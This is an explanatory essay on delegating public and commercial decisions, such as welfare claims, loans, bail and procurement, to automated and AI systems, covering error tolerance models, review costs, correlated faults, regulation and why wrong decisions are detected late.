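# Delegating economic and political decisions to AI systems: which errors are tolerable and why they are found late

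## What is handed over when a machine decides

Delegating a decision to an automated system means letting the system's output settle it. An organisation can do this formally, through a law or policy that gives effect to the output, or informally, when staff who are free to reject the output almost never do. Governments delegate decisions about benefits, taxes and fees; firms delegate prices, loans and trades. An automated decision is one that software produces, using fixed rules, a statistical model or an AI agent. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), cites the Attorney-General's Department as saying that most automated decision-making in the federal government runs on fairly simple rules, typically to work out a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Since 2001,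 Australian social security law has let the head of the responsible department use computer programs for any decision that an officer could make.

### A benefit claim from form to payment

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) follows a claim for unemployment benefit through the system in a US state. The claimant fills in a form. An official called an adjudicator then mainly has to decide whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own. The first question is mostly arithmetic on wage records. The second requires a judgement about what happened, since a person who left to look after a sick relative may qualify and a person who simply walked out may not.

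Software can be used at any stage of a claim. Near the start, text recognition turns a scanned letter into readable text, and a simple program detects a blank answer and sends the claimant a follow-up question. Other tools summarise or translate documents, group similar cases for adjudicators to work through together, or check a draft decision for slips. Later, a program may flag the claim as suspected fraud or write a preliminary decision for the adjudicator to confirm. At the end, software can decide the whole claim, or some of the issues in it, with no person involved, which Martin and colleagues call auto-adjudication. The decision then leads to a payment or a refusal letter.

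A person can correct the data before the program runs, check the output before it takes effect, or reconsider the case afterwards, usually because the claimant has appealed. Human review means that a person checks a decision, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. An official who can see the result but has no authority to change it is not reviewing it in this sense. The timing of a review also matters, because a claimant who wins on appeal has already gone weeks or months without the money.

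Martin and colleagues conclude that scrutiny should rise with a system's autonomy. They were arguing against a draft US federal rule of 2023 that would have applied one set of safeguards to any AI tool with a meaningful influence on who gets benefits. A program that refuses claims on its own has such an influence, but text recognition arguably does too. They argue that the risks may differ more within benefits work than between benefits and other fields. The final rule of March 2024 was milder but kept the yes-or-no test. Regardless of the rule's merits, a description such as "the agency uses AI in welfare" is of little use unless it also says at which step the AI is used and what happens to its output.

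### Rules, predictions and agents

With fixed rules, people write out the conditions in advance, and the same inputs always give the same output. Under one such rule, a claimant with more than £16,000 in savings generally cannot receive Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice requiring banks to check benefit recipients' accounts against such rules and report the ones that match, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements* (2026).

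Rule-based systems can fail on a large scale if nobody audits them properly. In *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* (2026), written for the Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Diane Hoffmann calls older rule-based systems transparent and relatively easy to audit, but she also describes a large failure involving them. In 2023, US states used rule-based software to recheck who was still eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and hundreds of thousands of people improperly lost their cover. Hoffmann blames programming errors, bad data and weak oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which charged people with welfare debts calculated by averaging their incomes, also ran on simple rules.

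Statistical prediction uses a machine-learning model rather than a rule that someone has written. The model finds patterns in past cases that had a certain outcome, and scores each new case by how closely it resembles them. It therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation wants. For example, an agency that wants to find incorrect payments can train a model only on the incorrect payments its staff have already found. If staff used to look harder at one group of claimants, more of the known errors will come from that group, and the model will give its members higher scores even if they are no more likely to be overpaid.

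An AI agent takes on more than a system that only produces a score. It is usually a language model with access to other software, so it can look up a record, fill in a form, send a message or place an order, choosing each step based on the last. The organisation then hands over the handling of the whole case, and an official may have no single output to check before something happens. Public bodies seem to have made only modest use of agents so far. According to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*, the DWP sought bids in January 2026 for a "conversational AI agent" that would work out what callers want and route them to the right person. But generative AI use is growing fast from a low base. Hoffmann cites a US audit in which the number of uses at 11 federal agencies rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024, though this figure counts projects and doesn't show how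 many of them make decisions.

### Deciding, recommending and selecting

An agency whose officials almost always follow a program's recommendations has in practice delegated its decisions, even though officials formally make them. Many agencies answer worries about automation by pointing out that the system only recommends. But suppose a program makes recommendations on 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and officials depart from its recommendation in ten cases. The program's output then determines the result in the other 990. Even if all ten departures correct mistakes, 40 wrong decisions still go out under an official's name.

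Officials should usually agree with a program that is right 99 times in 100, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they have stopped thinking. The number that matters is how many wrong recommendations they catch, and counting them requires knowing which ones were wrong. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias. For this reason Martin and colleagues want agencies to evaluate the official and the software together.

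Selecting cases for review is a lesser form of delegation. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. Sarah Healey, the department's senior civil servant, described the model as a way for officials to prioritise cases, and the department said that a member of staff would always decide what happens to a claim after selection. By that account, the DWP has kept the decision about entitlement and delegated part of the decision about who has to go through a review.

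The smaller decision can still harm claimants. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so about four in five put a claimant through the process and find nothing wrong. The group also said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. The fair test of the trial seems to be whether the model raises the 21 per cent without singling out such groups for review. The £1.7 billion that the department credits to Targeted Case Reviews is irrelevant to that test because it covers savings the review programme had already made. The DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, which will make it harder for claimants to learn why it picked them.

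How much of the decision is handed over also depends on what officials do with a flag. The Department for Work and Pensions, announcing the bank checks in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* (2026), described a flag as a prompt for further enquiries, not a sign of wrongdoing. If an agency instead treats a flagged claim as suspected fraud without investigating further, Martin and colleagues place the practice close to full automation, even though the software could be identical.

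### Scattered and systematic error

A benefits office that handles 100,000 claims a year might get 2,000 of them wrong. The mistakes may be scattered, with one clerk misreading a letter and another mistyping a figure, so that some claimants get too much and others too little. Or they may all come from a systematic error, a single fault that causes the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, such as a program that misreads the wages of everyone whose employer pays every four weeks. The error rate is 2 per cent either way, so a manager cannot tell from the rate alone which problem the office has. Scattered errors have no single cause to remove, so the office has to correct 2,000 separate mistakes. One repair would stop the systematic error, but until then it affects every applicant who is paid every four weeks, always in the same direction.

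Systematic errors also occur without computers. In February 2026 the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, reported that flawed guidance had led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to incorrectly record 26,000 carers as overpaid. The department wrongly pursued some of them for debt, and it expects to spend about two years reviewing 200,000 cases to find everyone affected. Software makes this kind of error harder to interrupt, because a program keeps applying the rule in cases where a clerk who noticed an absurd result could stop and ask a colleague.

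Detection delay is the time from the first wrong decision to the moment when someone able to stop the system knows of the fault. The definition specifies someone able to stop the system because the people affected may know much sooner. A carer who receives a baseless debt letter, for example, knows of the error that day but has no power over the guidance. One person's complaint becomes knowledge of a fault through a verified outcome, which is later evidence that shows whether a particular decision was right.

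### The case for delegation

People who favour delegation start with the number of cases to be decided. Universal Credit had 8.34 million claimants in December 2025, almost a million more than a year earlier, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants* (2026). Most of the increase came from people moving from older benefits, but each still has a claim that a person or a machine must assess and keep up to date.

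Speed also matters. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, US states paid 97 per cent of unemployment claims on time, but when applications surged the share fell below 60 per cent. Martin and colleagues, who give these figures, treat delay as a harm in itself and point to the tens of thousands of veterans who died while waiting for a decision on their applications for care. They also deny that human decisions are accurate. In 2022 nearly half of the refusals in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, either rested on a wrong human decision or went out without proper notice. The figure combines the two, so it does not mean that half of those people were entitled to help. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee put overpayments caused by official error at £1 billion in 2024–25, and underpayments at £1.2 billion.

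*DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (National Audit Office, 2026) gives the clearest example of a cost saving. The DWP built a machine-learning model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that a caseworker can intervene early. The department estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the work of 49 full-time staff. A false alarm presumably does little harm, since it only takes some of a caseworker's time and gives a parent an unnecessary call. Such an error may well be tolerable, meaning that its expected harm, spread and reversibility make the system worth using despite it.

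The last argument is consistency, which the OAIC names alongside efficiency as the benefit that Australian automation laws were meant to bring. Two people with the same facts should get the same answer. Fixed rules applied to the same data ensure that they do, while adjudicators with different habits may not. But the same consistency turns a single fault into a systematic error. Together, the figures make a strong case that benefits offices need help, but they do not show that any particular system will make fewer or milder mistakes than the staff it relieves.

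One way to find out is to start small. The DWP began its bank checks with what IBTimes UK calls a controlled test-and-learn phase. The department will look at data quality and the effect on customers before it expands the scheme. This is close to an exposure cap, which limits how many decisions, or how much money, a system may affect before somebody checks its results.

### How much governments have handed over

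Outsiders often cannot tell whether a government agency automates its decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to see what a member of the public could find. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. The OAIC found evidence elsewhere that two more agencies automated decisions without disclosing it. It did not ask the agencies directly, and some may not use their authority, so the search does not show how many automate decisions.

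One regulator in the sample had published a statement that it used no AI in its decisions without human oversight, while a program in its online portal calculated the fees that applicants pay. The statement may well have been true, since a fee calculator is not AI, but it would have misled readers. *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reports a new duty that starts on 10 December 2026. Privacy policies must then describe the types of decision that computer programs make when those decisions could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The wording covers any computer program, so the duty can apply to a fee calculator.

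The Albanian government claimed to have delegated more than it had. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an animated figure, as the world's first AI minister. He said it would oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works, where corruption is a long-standing problem. According to DW, Diella began as the digital assistant on the government's online services portal. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) looked for legal and technical substance behind the announcement and judged the announcement to be closer to political communication. Her understanding was that the state would buy a separate AI system for procurement.

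The 2024 amendments to the procurement law allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions, monitor contracts, and freeze or unfreeze a tender when a bidder complains. Only freezing or unfreezing a tender would directly decide something for a company. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Two months later *Rama on the new procurement model*, from the Albanian news site Albeu, reported that work on the new system was only beginning and that AI was expected to analyse risk and prepare documents. Rama has said that Diella does not make final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

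As far as anyone has shown, the minister awards no contracts. The government never named a person who would be legally responsible if the minister did, and the opposition has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. The question is about a responsibility gap, a situation in which a decision has done harm but nobody can fairly or practically be held to account for it.

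## When an error is worth accepting

Any system that decides thousands of cases will get some wrong, so an organisation that wants to delegate decisions has to know how many mistakes it can tolerate. Juan Mateos-Garcia of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, proposed a simple way to work this out in Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017). His example is a company that matches adverts with millions of online videos, too many for staff to match by hand. His method applies to both fixed rules and machine learning, because it depends only on how often the program is right and what happens when it is wrong.

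### The break-even accuracy

Accuracy, *a*, is the probability that the program decides a case correctly. The reward, *r*, is what a correct decision is worth, and the penalty, *p*, is what a wrong one costs. The program earns the reward with probability *a* and incurs the penalty with probability 1 − *a*, so its expected value, meaning its average over many decisions, is

*E* = *ar* − (1 − *a*)*p*

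Delegation pays when this is above zero, which requires *ar* to be greater than (1 − *a*)*p*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*r* gives

*a*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/*r*

Using a program to make decisions is worthwhile only if the odds of a correct decision exceed the ratio of penalty to reward. Suppose a correct decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 19. The odds must then be better than 19 to 1, so the program breaks even at 95 per cent accuracy. At 97 per cent it gains 0.97 − 0.03 × 19, or 0.40 per decision. At 94 per cent it loses 0.20. Each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.20 per decision, because replacing a wrong decision with a correct one gains 1 and avoids losing 19.

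When errors do little harm, a system can be less accurate and still be worth using. Viewers ignore a bad film recommendation, so a streaming service can use a fairly inaccurate program. Mateos-Garcia suggests that firms try unproven systems in such settings first. He also thinks the model explains why YouTube stopped placing adverts on some little-watched videos in 2017. A correct match earned almost nothing there, while an advert beside an offensive video could cost a great deal.

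Accuracy can be a misleading number to put into the formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, gives an example. If fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a program that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time. It would pass the 95 per cent test above even though it makes the same prediction for everyone.

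Using the same penalty for every error is another simplification, and Mateos-Garcia lists varying penalties among the things he left out. A benefits office that pays someone who doesn't qualify loses some money, while a wrongful refusal may leave a family without rent. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a wrong payment and 33 for a wrong refusal, an average of 19. A program that is 97 per cent accurate then gains 0.82 per decision if all its mistakes are wrong payments, but loses 0.02 if they are all wrong refusals. An office therefore needs to know which mistakes a program makes as well as how many.

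### Paying for a second look

An organisation can also pay people to check some of the decisions. Let *k* be the share they check, and assume for now that a reviewer corrects every mistake in it. Of all decisions, a share (1 − *a*)*k* are mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and each of these now earns the reward. A share (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*) are mistakes that nobody checks, and each still incurs the penalty. With *c* as the cost of review per decision made, the expected value is

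*E* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*kr* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)*p* − *c*

Subtracting the value without review leaves (1 − *a*)*kr* + (1 − *a*)*kp* − *c*, so review pays when

(*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* > *c*

The equation for this step in Mateos-Garcia's post has a slip. It multiplies the penalty by *k* where it should have 1 − *k*, so a company that checked nothing would pay no penalties at all. His final condition is nevertheless the correct one. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 19, it gives these values:

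| Accuracy | Value per decision without review | Most that one check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | −0.20 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 97% | +0.40 | 0.60 |
| 99% | +0.80 | 0.20 |

If every check costs the same and reviewers pick cases at random, each check has the same expected benefit, so the office should check either everything or nothing. Partial review makes more sense when reviewers can tell which cases are doubtful. Suppose a program is 97 per cent accurate and half of its mistakes fall in one tenth of its cases. In every 100 decisions, checking those ten cases corrects 1.5 mistakes on average, so each check is worth 3.00 instead of 0.60.

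Mateos-Garcia admits that the perfect reviewer is a very strong assumption. If the same program makes 1,000 decisions and 30 are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions will correct 15 mistakes and create about 19 new ones. The office would then be paying for review that increases the total number of mistakes.

He also expects review to take up more of the budget as a system grows, because an improvement to the program applies to every later decision, but a reviewer checks cases one at a time. Meanwhile, the program has to process more unusual cases, and people have more reason to game it. He therefore expects accuracy to fall eventually, though he calls this a prior and offers no data for it.

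### Faults that strike together

Mateos-Garcia assumes that the results of decisions are independent. If an office makes 10,000 decisions, each with its own separate 1 per cent chance of error, it should expect about 100 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the only source of error is instead a single fault that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and would make every decision wrong, the average is still 100 mistakes, but the office has a 99 per cent chance of making none and a 1 per cent chance of making 10,000.

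With the reward and penalty used above, the expected value of the whole batch is 8,000 in both cases. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be within a few hundred of that. With the shared fault, the office either gains 10,000 or loses 190,000.

Most real systems lie in between, and even a weak link between errors matters. Statisticians measure this link by a correlation that runs from 0, for independent errors, to 1, for errors that always occur together. In this example, a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of decisions raises the spread from about 10 mistakes to about 100.

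Each mistake may also do more harm when many arrive together. An appeals office that can rehear 500 cases a year could easily handle 100 scattered mistakes, but would need twenty years to rehear 10,000. Fixing the program doesn't help the people already waiting for a rehearing, and their number grows until the error is found.

### Choices that are hard to undo

The expected value of a choice leaves out whether anyone can reverse it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of wild land as their example. A government cannot restore the land after building on it, but if it waits, it can still build later. If waiting will bring better information, keeping the choice open has value even for a government that is not averse to risk. Economists call this option value.

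The same reasoning applies to an agency deciding whether to let a program replace its adjudicators for three years. The agency believes the program is equally likely to be 97 or 94 per cent accurate. Relative to the adjudicators, the program is worth 0.40 per decision if it is 97 per cent accurate and −0.20 if it is 94 per cent accurate, an average of 0.10. For simplicity, the agency makes one decision a year.

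If the agency dismisses its staff at once and cannot rehire them, its expected gain over the three years is 0.30. It could instead spend the first year running the program alongside the staff, without acting on its output, and adopt it only if it proves to be the better version. That plan has an even chance of gaining 0.40 a year for the remaining two years, so its expected gain is 0.40. Waiting is therefore better, even though the program has a positive expected value from the first day.

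Starting at once would be better still if the agency could drop the program after a year at no cost. It would earn 0.10 on average in the first year and then keep the program only if it was good, for a total of 0.50. That is 0.10 more than it would get by waiting, so the agency should be willing to pay up to 0.10 to stay able to go back, for example by retaining some experienced adjudicators.

This assumes that a year of use shows how accurate the program is. If nobody checks its decisions, the agency will know no more after a year than at the start, and waiting gains it nothing. Waiting can also do permanent harm when the existing service is slow, because some claimants will suffer while they wait for a decision. And an agency may be able to reverse a decision but not its effects. It can refund a wrongly claimed debt within a week, but the refund will not return the flat to a tenant who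 was evicted.

### Who pays the penalty

The formula also doesn't account for who gets the reward and who bears the penalty. Suppose the organisation that uses the program gets the whole reward of 1 but bears only 1 of the 19 units of penalty, while the people the program decides about bear the other 18. At 94 per cent accuracy, the organisation gains an average of 0.94 − 0.06, or 0.88, per decision, and those people lose an average of 1.08. The program still does more harm than good overall, by the same 0.20 as before, but the organisation has good reason to keep using it and would break even at 50 per cent accuracy. It also has little reason to pay for review, because a check that is worth 1.20 to everyone together is worth only 0.12 to the organisation.

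Mateos-Garcia notes that some costs fall outside the organisation, and that vulnerable people may suffer higher penalties from errors that are less likely to be detected. Kolt (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that companies that build AI systems do not bear the cost of harm spread thinly across society, and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards.

Individual officials face a similar mismatch. If a judge releases a defendant who then misses trial, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge keeps a harmless defendant in jail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* suggests that this difference may push judges and lenders towards harsher decisions than are good for society.

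A program's recommendation can change the consequences an official faces for a mistake. Alex Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright reads this as consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when an algorithm has recommended release. On that reading, the recommendation influences judges partly by protecting them from blame, whatever information it contains. That may have been useful here if judges were already too harsh, but a harsh recommendation could presumably offer the same protection.

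### Losses that end the business

An average over many decisions is useful only to an organisation that survives to make them. A trading program might gain 1 per cent of a firm's capital on each trade, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of it instead. Each trade would have an expected return of about 0.9 per cent, but the firm would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trades and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000. Gains from earlier trades would not help, because they would be part of the capital lost.

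If the firm let the program trade with only a small part of its money, it could survive the same fault. A cap on exposure can therefore make sense even when it lowers the expected return.

Kolt is concerned with ruin on a larger scale. He borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who used it in studying financial crises to describe extreme events that are hard to predict but seem easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include malfunctions in AI systems that run critical infrastructure or control access to essential services. Nobody has a reliable probability for such events to put into the formula. A regulator could always assume the worst case, but it would then have to forbid many useful things.

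### What regulators call tolerable

Safety regulators were deciding which risks to accept long before they had to think about AI. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out unacceptable risks, whatever their benefits, in all but exceptional circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people put up with them in return for a benefit.

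To stay in the tolerable region, organisations must assess the risk properly, review it periodically, and keep the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, a firm must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than Mateos-Garcia's test for review, under which a firm would refuse to pay 0.70 for a check worth 0.60. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the firm would have to pay up to 1.80 for the same check.

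The Ministry of Defence (2013) distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. Tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible, whereas society will take an acceptable risk as it is. By this standard, an agency that finds its program's error rate tolerable still has to monitor that rate and lower it when it can.

HSE treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. The upper limit is about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people together. For a major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Exactly 50 deaths every 5,000 years would average one a century, which would seem low if people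 died one at a time, but HSE also takes account of how many die at once.

These figures can't be used to set how many false debts a benefits office may issue, and HSE offers them only as guidelines. The structure of HSE's framework is easier to apply to such decisions. HSE criticises pure cost-benefit tests for having no upper limit on risk, since some consequences may be too extreme to risk however unlikely they are. It also criticises fixed individual limits, because regulators who apply them often end up planning for unrealistic worst cases. Its framework combines the two by setting a limit above which no benefit can justify the risk, and weighing costs and benefits below it. HSE expects stricter precautions when the risk is more uncertain or the harm is harder to reverse. It also recognises that a risk that is low on average may be unfair to vulnerable groups. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing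 its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach with fewer numbers. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 will require providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and control those they cannot eliminate. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall, but Article 9 sets no figure for "acceptable". The Act's recitals say that its definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A scheme that ran on simple arithmetic, as Robodebt did, could therefore fall outside these duties however many people it harmed.

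### The comparison with human deciders

Staff make mistakes too, and a benefits office cannot stop deciding claims. If its adjudicators are right 92 per cent of the time, each decision is worth −0.60 on average at the stakes used above. If a program is right 94 per cent of the time, the average is −0.20. Both fall short of the 95 per cent break-even point, but the office does less harm with the program. When a decision has to be made anyway, the test is whether the program does better than the people it would replace, after allowing for any difference in cost.

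The best-known evidence that a program can do so comes from bail hearings in the United States, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would commit crimes or fail to appear if released, then simulated the results if the model had made the decisions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people in jail. In another, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

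Such comparisons are difficult because courts observe only what released defendants do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used the effectively random assignment of cases to judges. Defendants released by more lenient judges showed how similar people jailed by stricter judges might have behaved. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the judges' mistakes, judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, has since described criminal justice more broadly as inconsistent, with the same judge treating similar cases differently from day to day.

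These results made a good case for trying such a model, but they came from a simulation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most of the tools that courts actually use are simpler and rely on older statistical methods instead of machine learning. They also found that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results, and that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

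A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a much less favourable result for one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment. The tool computes risk scores from a person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, with the judge shown the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Compared with the judge, the tool on its own would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

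Whether the judge did better than the tool depends on how bad one considers needless cash bail compared with releasing someone who then misses a court date. The evidence favoured the judge if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad. When the concern was new violent crime instead of a missed court date, the threshold was 0.35. Below these ratios the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too.

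The trial covered a single county and a simple scoring tool, so it does not refute the 2018 simulation of a more complex model. Because the tool never decided a case by itself, the researchers could estimate only a range for how well it would have performed alone. By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In the study's working-paper version, the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Whether the tool or the judge does better seems to depend on which tool and which judge, so an agency has to test its own program against its own staff rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

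Even a local test can mislead if it compares only error rates. When 100 adjudicators decide 100 claims each, one who misapplies a rule affects 100 people, while a program that misapplies it affects all 10,000. Human errors are also partly correlated. The judges in the bail study tended to overrate the same kind of evidence, and the British officials who wrongly recorded carers as overpaid were all following the same flawed guidance. But staff who think differently from one another still give an agency some protection against a single fault, which it loses when it replaces them with a program.

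That protection can be worth as much as a better error rate. Suppose the staff are 96 per cent accurate, which is worth 0.20 per decision. The program is 97 per cent accurate in a normal year, which is worth 0.40, but each year it has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. Its average value is then 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.01 × 19, or about 0.21. The small chance of total failure cancels nearly all of the program's advantage over the staff. An agency that tested the program in a normal year would see no sign of this risk.

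## Why wrong decisions can go unnoticed

Once a program is in use, an organisation finds the program's mistakes by comparing its decisions with verified outcomes. But sometimes the outcome never appears, appears only years later, or is partly caused by the decision itself. The organisation can therefore check its figures honestly every month and still miss a serious fault.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

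A lender that refuses someone a loan never learns whether they would have repaid it, so its records show the losses from bad borrowers it approved but not the good borrowers it turned away by mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only the cases selected by an earlier decision have a label, meaning a recorded outcome. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known of a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they chose to examine further. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

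Wrong refusals can even make a program look better. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 5 per cent. A new program accepts only 400 of those 600, and 12 default, a rate of 3 per cent. But the other 200 would have defaulted on 18 loans and repaid 182. Refusing them was right only if a default costs the lender more than about ten times what a repaid loan earns. The lender cannot work this out, because it never learns how many of the 200 would have repaid.

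Testing the program on past borrowers doesn't solve the problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that accepted borrowers are the applicants whom an earlier model rated least risky, so a test on them overstates how well a new model will do with everyone who applies. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

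The resulting uncertainty can be very large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a credit-scoring study of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 defaulted, or 4.2 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would have been 1.7 per cent if all of them had repaid and 61 per cent if none had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the bank cannot rule out either from its records alone.

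Statisticians can narrow the range by making assumptions. If the bank based its decisions only on recorded information, they can compare refused applicants with similar accepted ones, as long as the bank accepted some people of every type. This comparison fails when a loan officer also used information that isn't in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject an applicant over a court judgment for debt although the model approved the loan. Judges at bail hearings also see things that aren't in any database. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) concludes that in such cases one can calculate only a range for an algorithm's performance without further assumptions.

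Another method relies on a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker found no usable one in the German data or in a second, much larger dataset. He argues that this was inevitable, because a bank that wants to predict default will already have used any characteristic that helps. A bank that uses all its useful information therefore has little left to check its refusals with.

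Kozodoi and colleagues used a set of loans that a lender had approved at random, including some it would normally have refused. This let them test methods that guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. Training a model on these guesses brought only modest gains. Correcting the estimate of the model's accuracy helped more. They calculate that a lender who used the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profit by about 8 per cent. The figure comes from one set of micro-loans, so other lenders may gain more or less.

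### What appeals can measure

Appeals supply some of the missing outcomes, but not necessarily an AI system's error rate. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Nearly all its members need prior authorisation, the insurer's approval in advance, for some kinds of care. The health policy research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those. Staff, outside contractors and software all play a part in these decisions, and KFF's figures do not separate them, so they cannot show how often an automated denial is wrong.

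Insurers overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials that people appealed, but people appealed only 11.5 of every 100 denials. Of every 100, insurers overturned about 9 and upheld about 2, and about 88 were never appealed. If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if all the unappealed ones were right, to about 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

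The uncertainty remains large even where people appeal more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives federal auditors' figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay, and the same arithmetic gives these ranges:

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Never appealed, per 100 denials | Possible share wrong |
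|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 88 | 9–98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 82 | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 69 | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 64 | 13–77% |

Even the lower ends of these ranges may be too high, because a denial overturned on appeal wasn't always a mistake. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. An insurer may also overturn a denial to protect its plan's public star rating. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there would harm the rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them.

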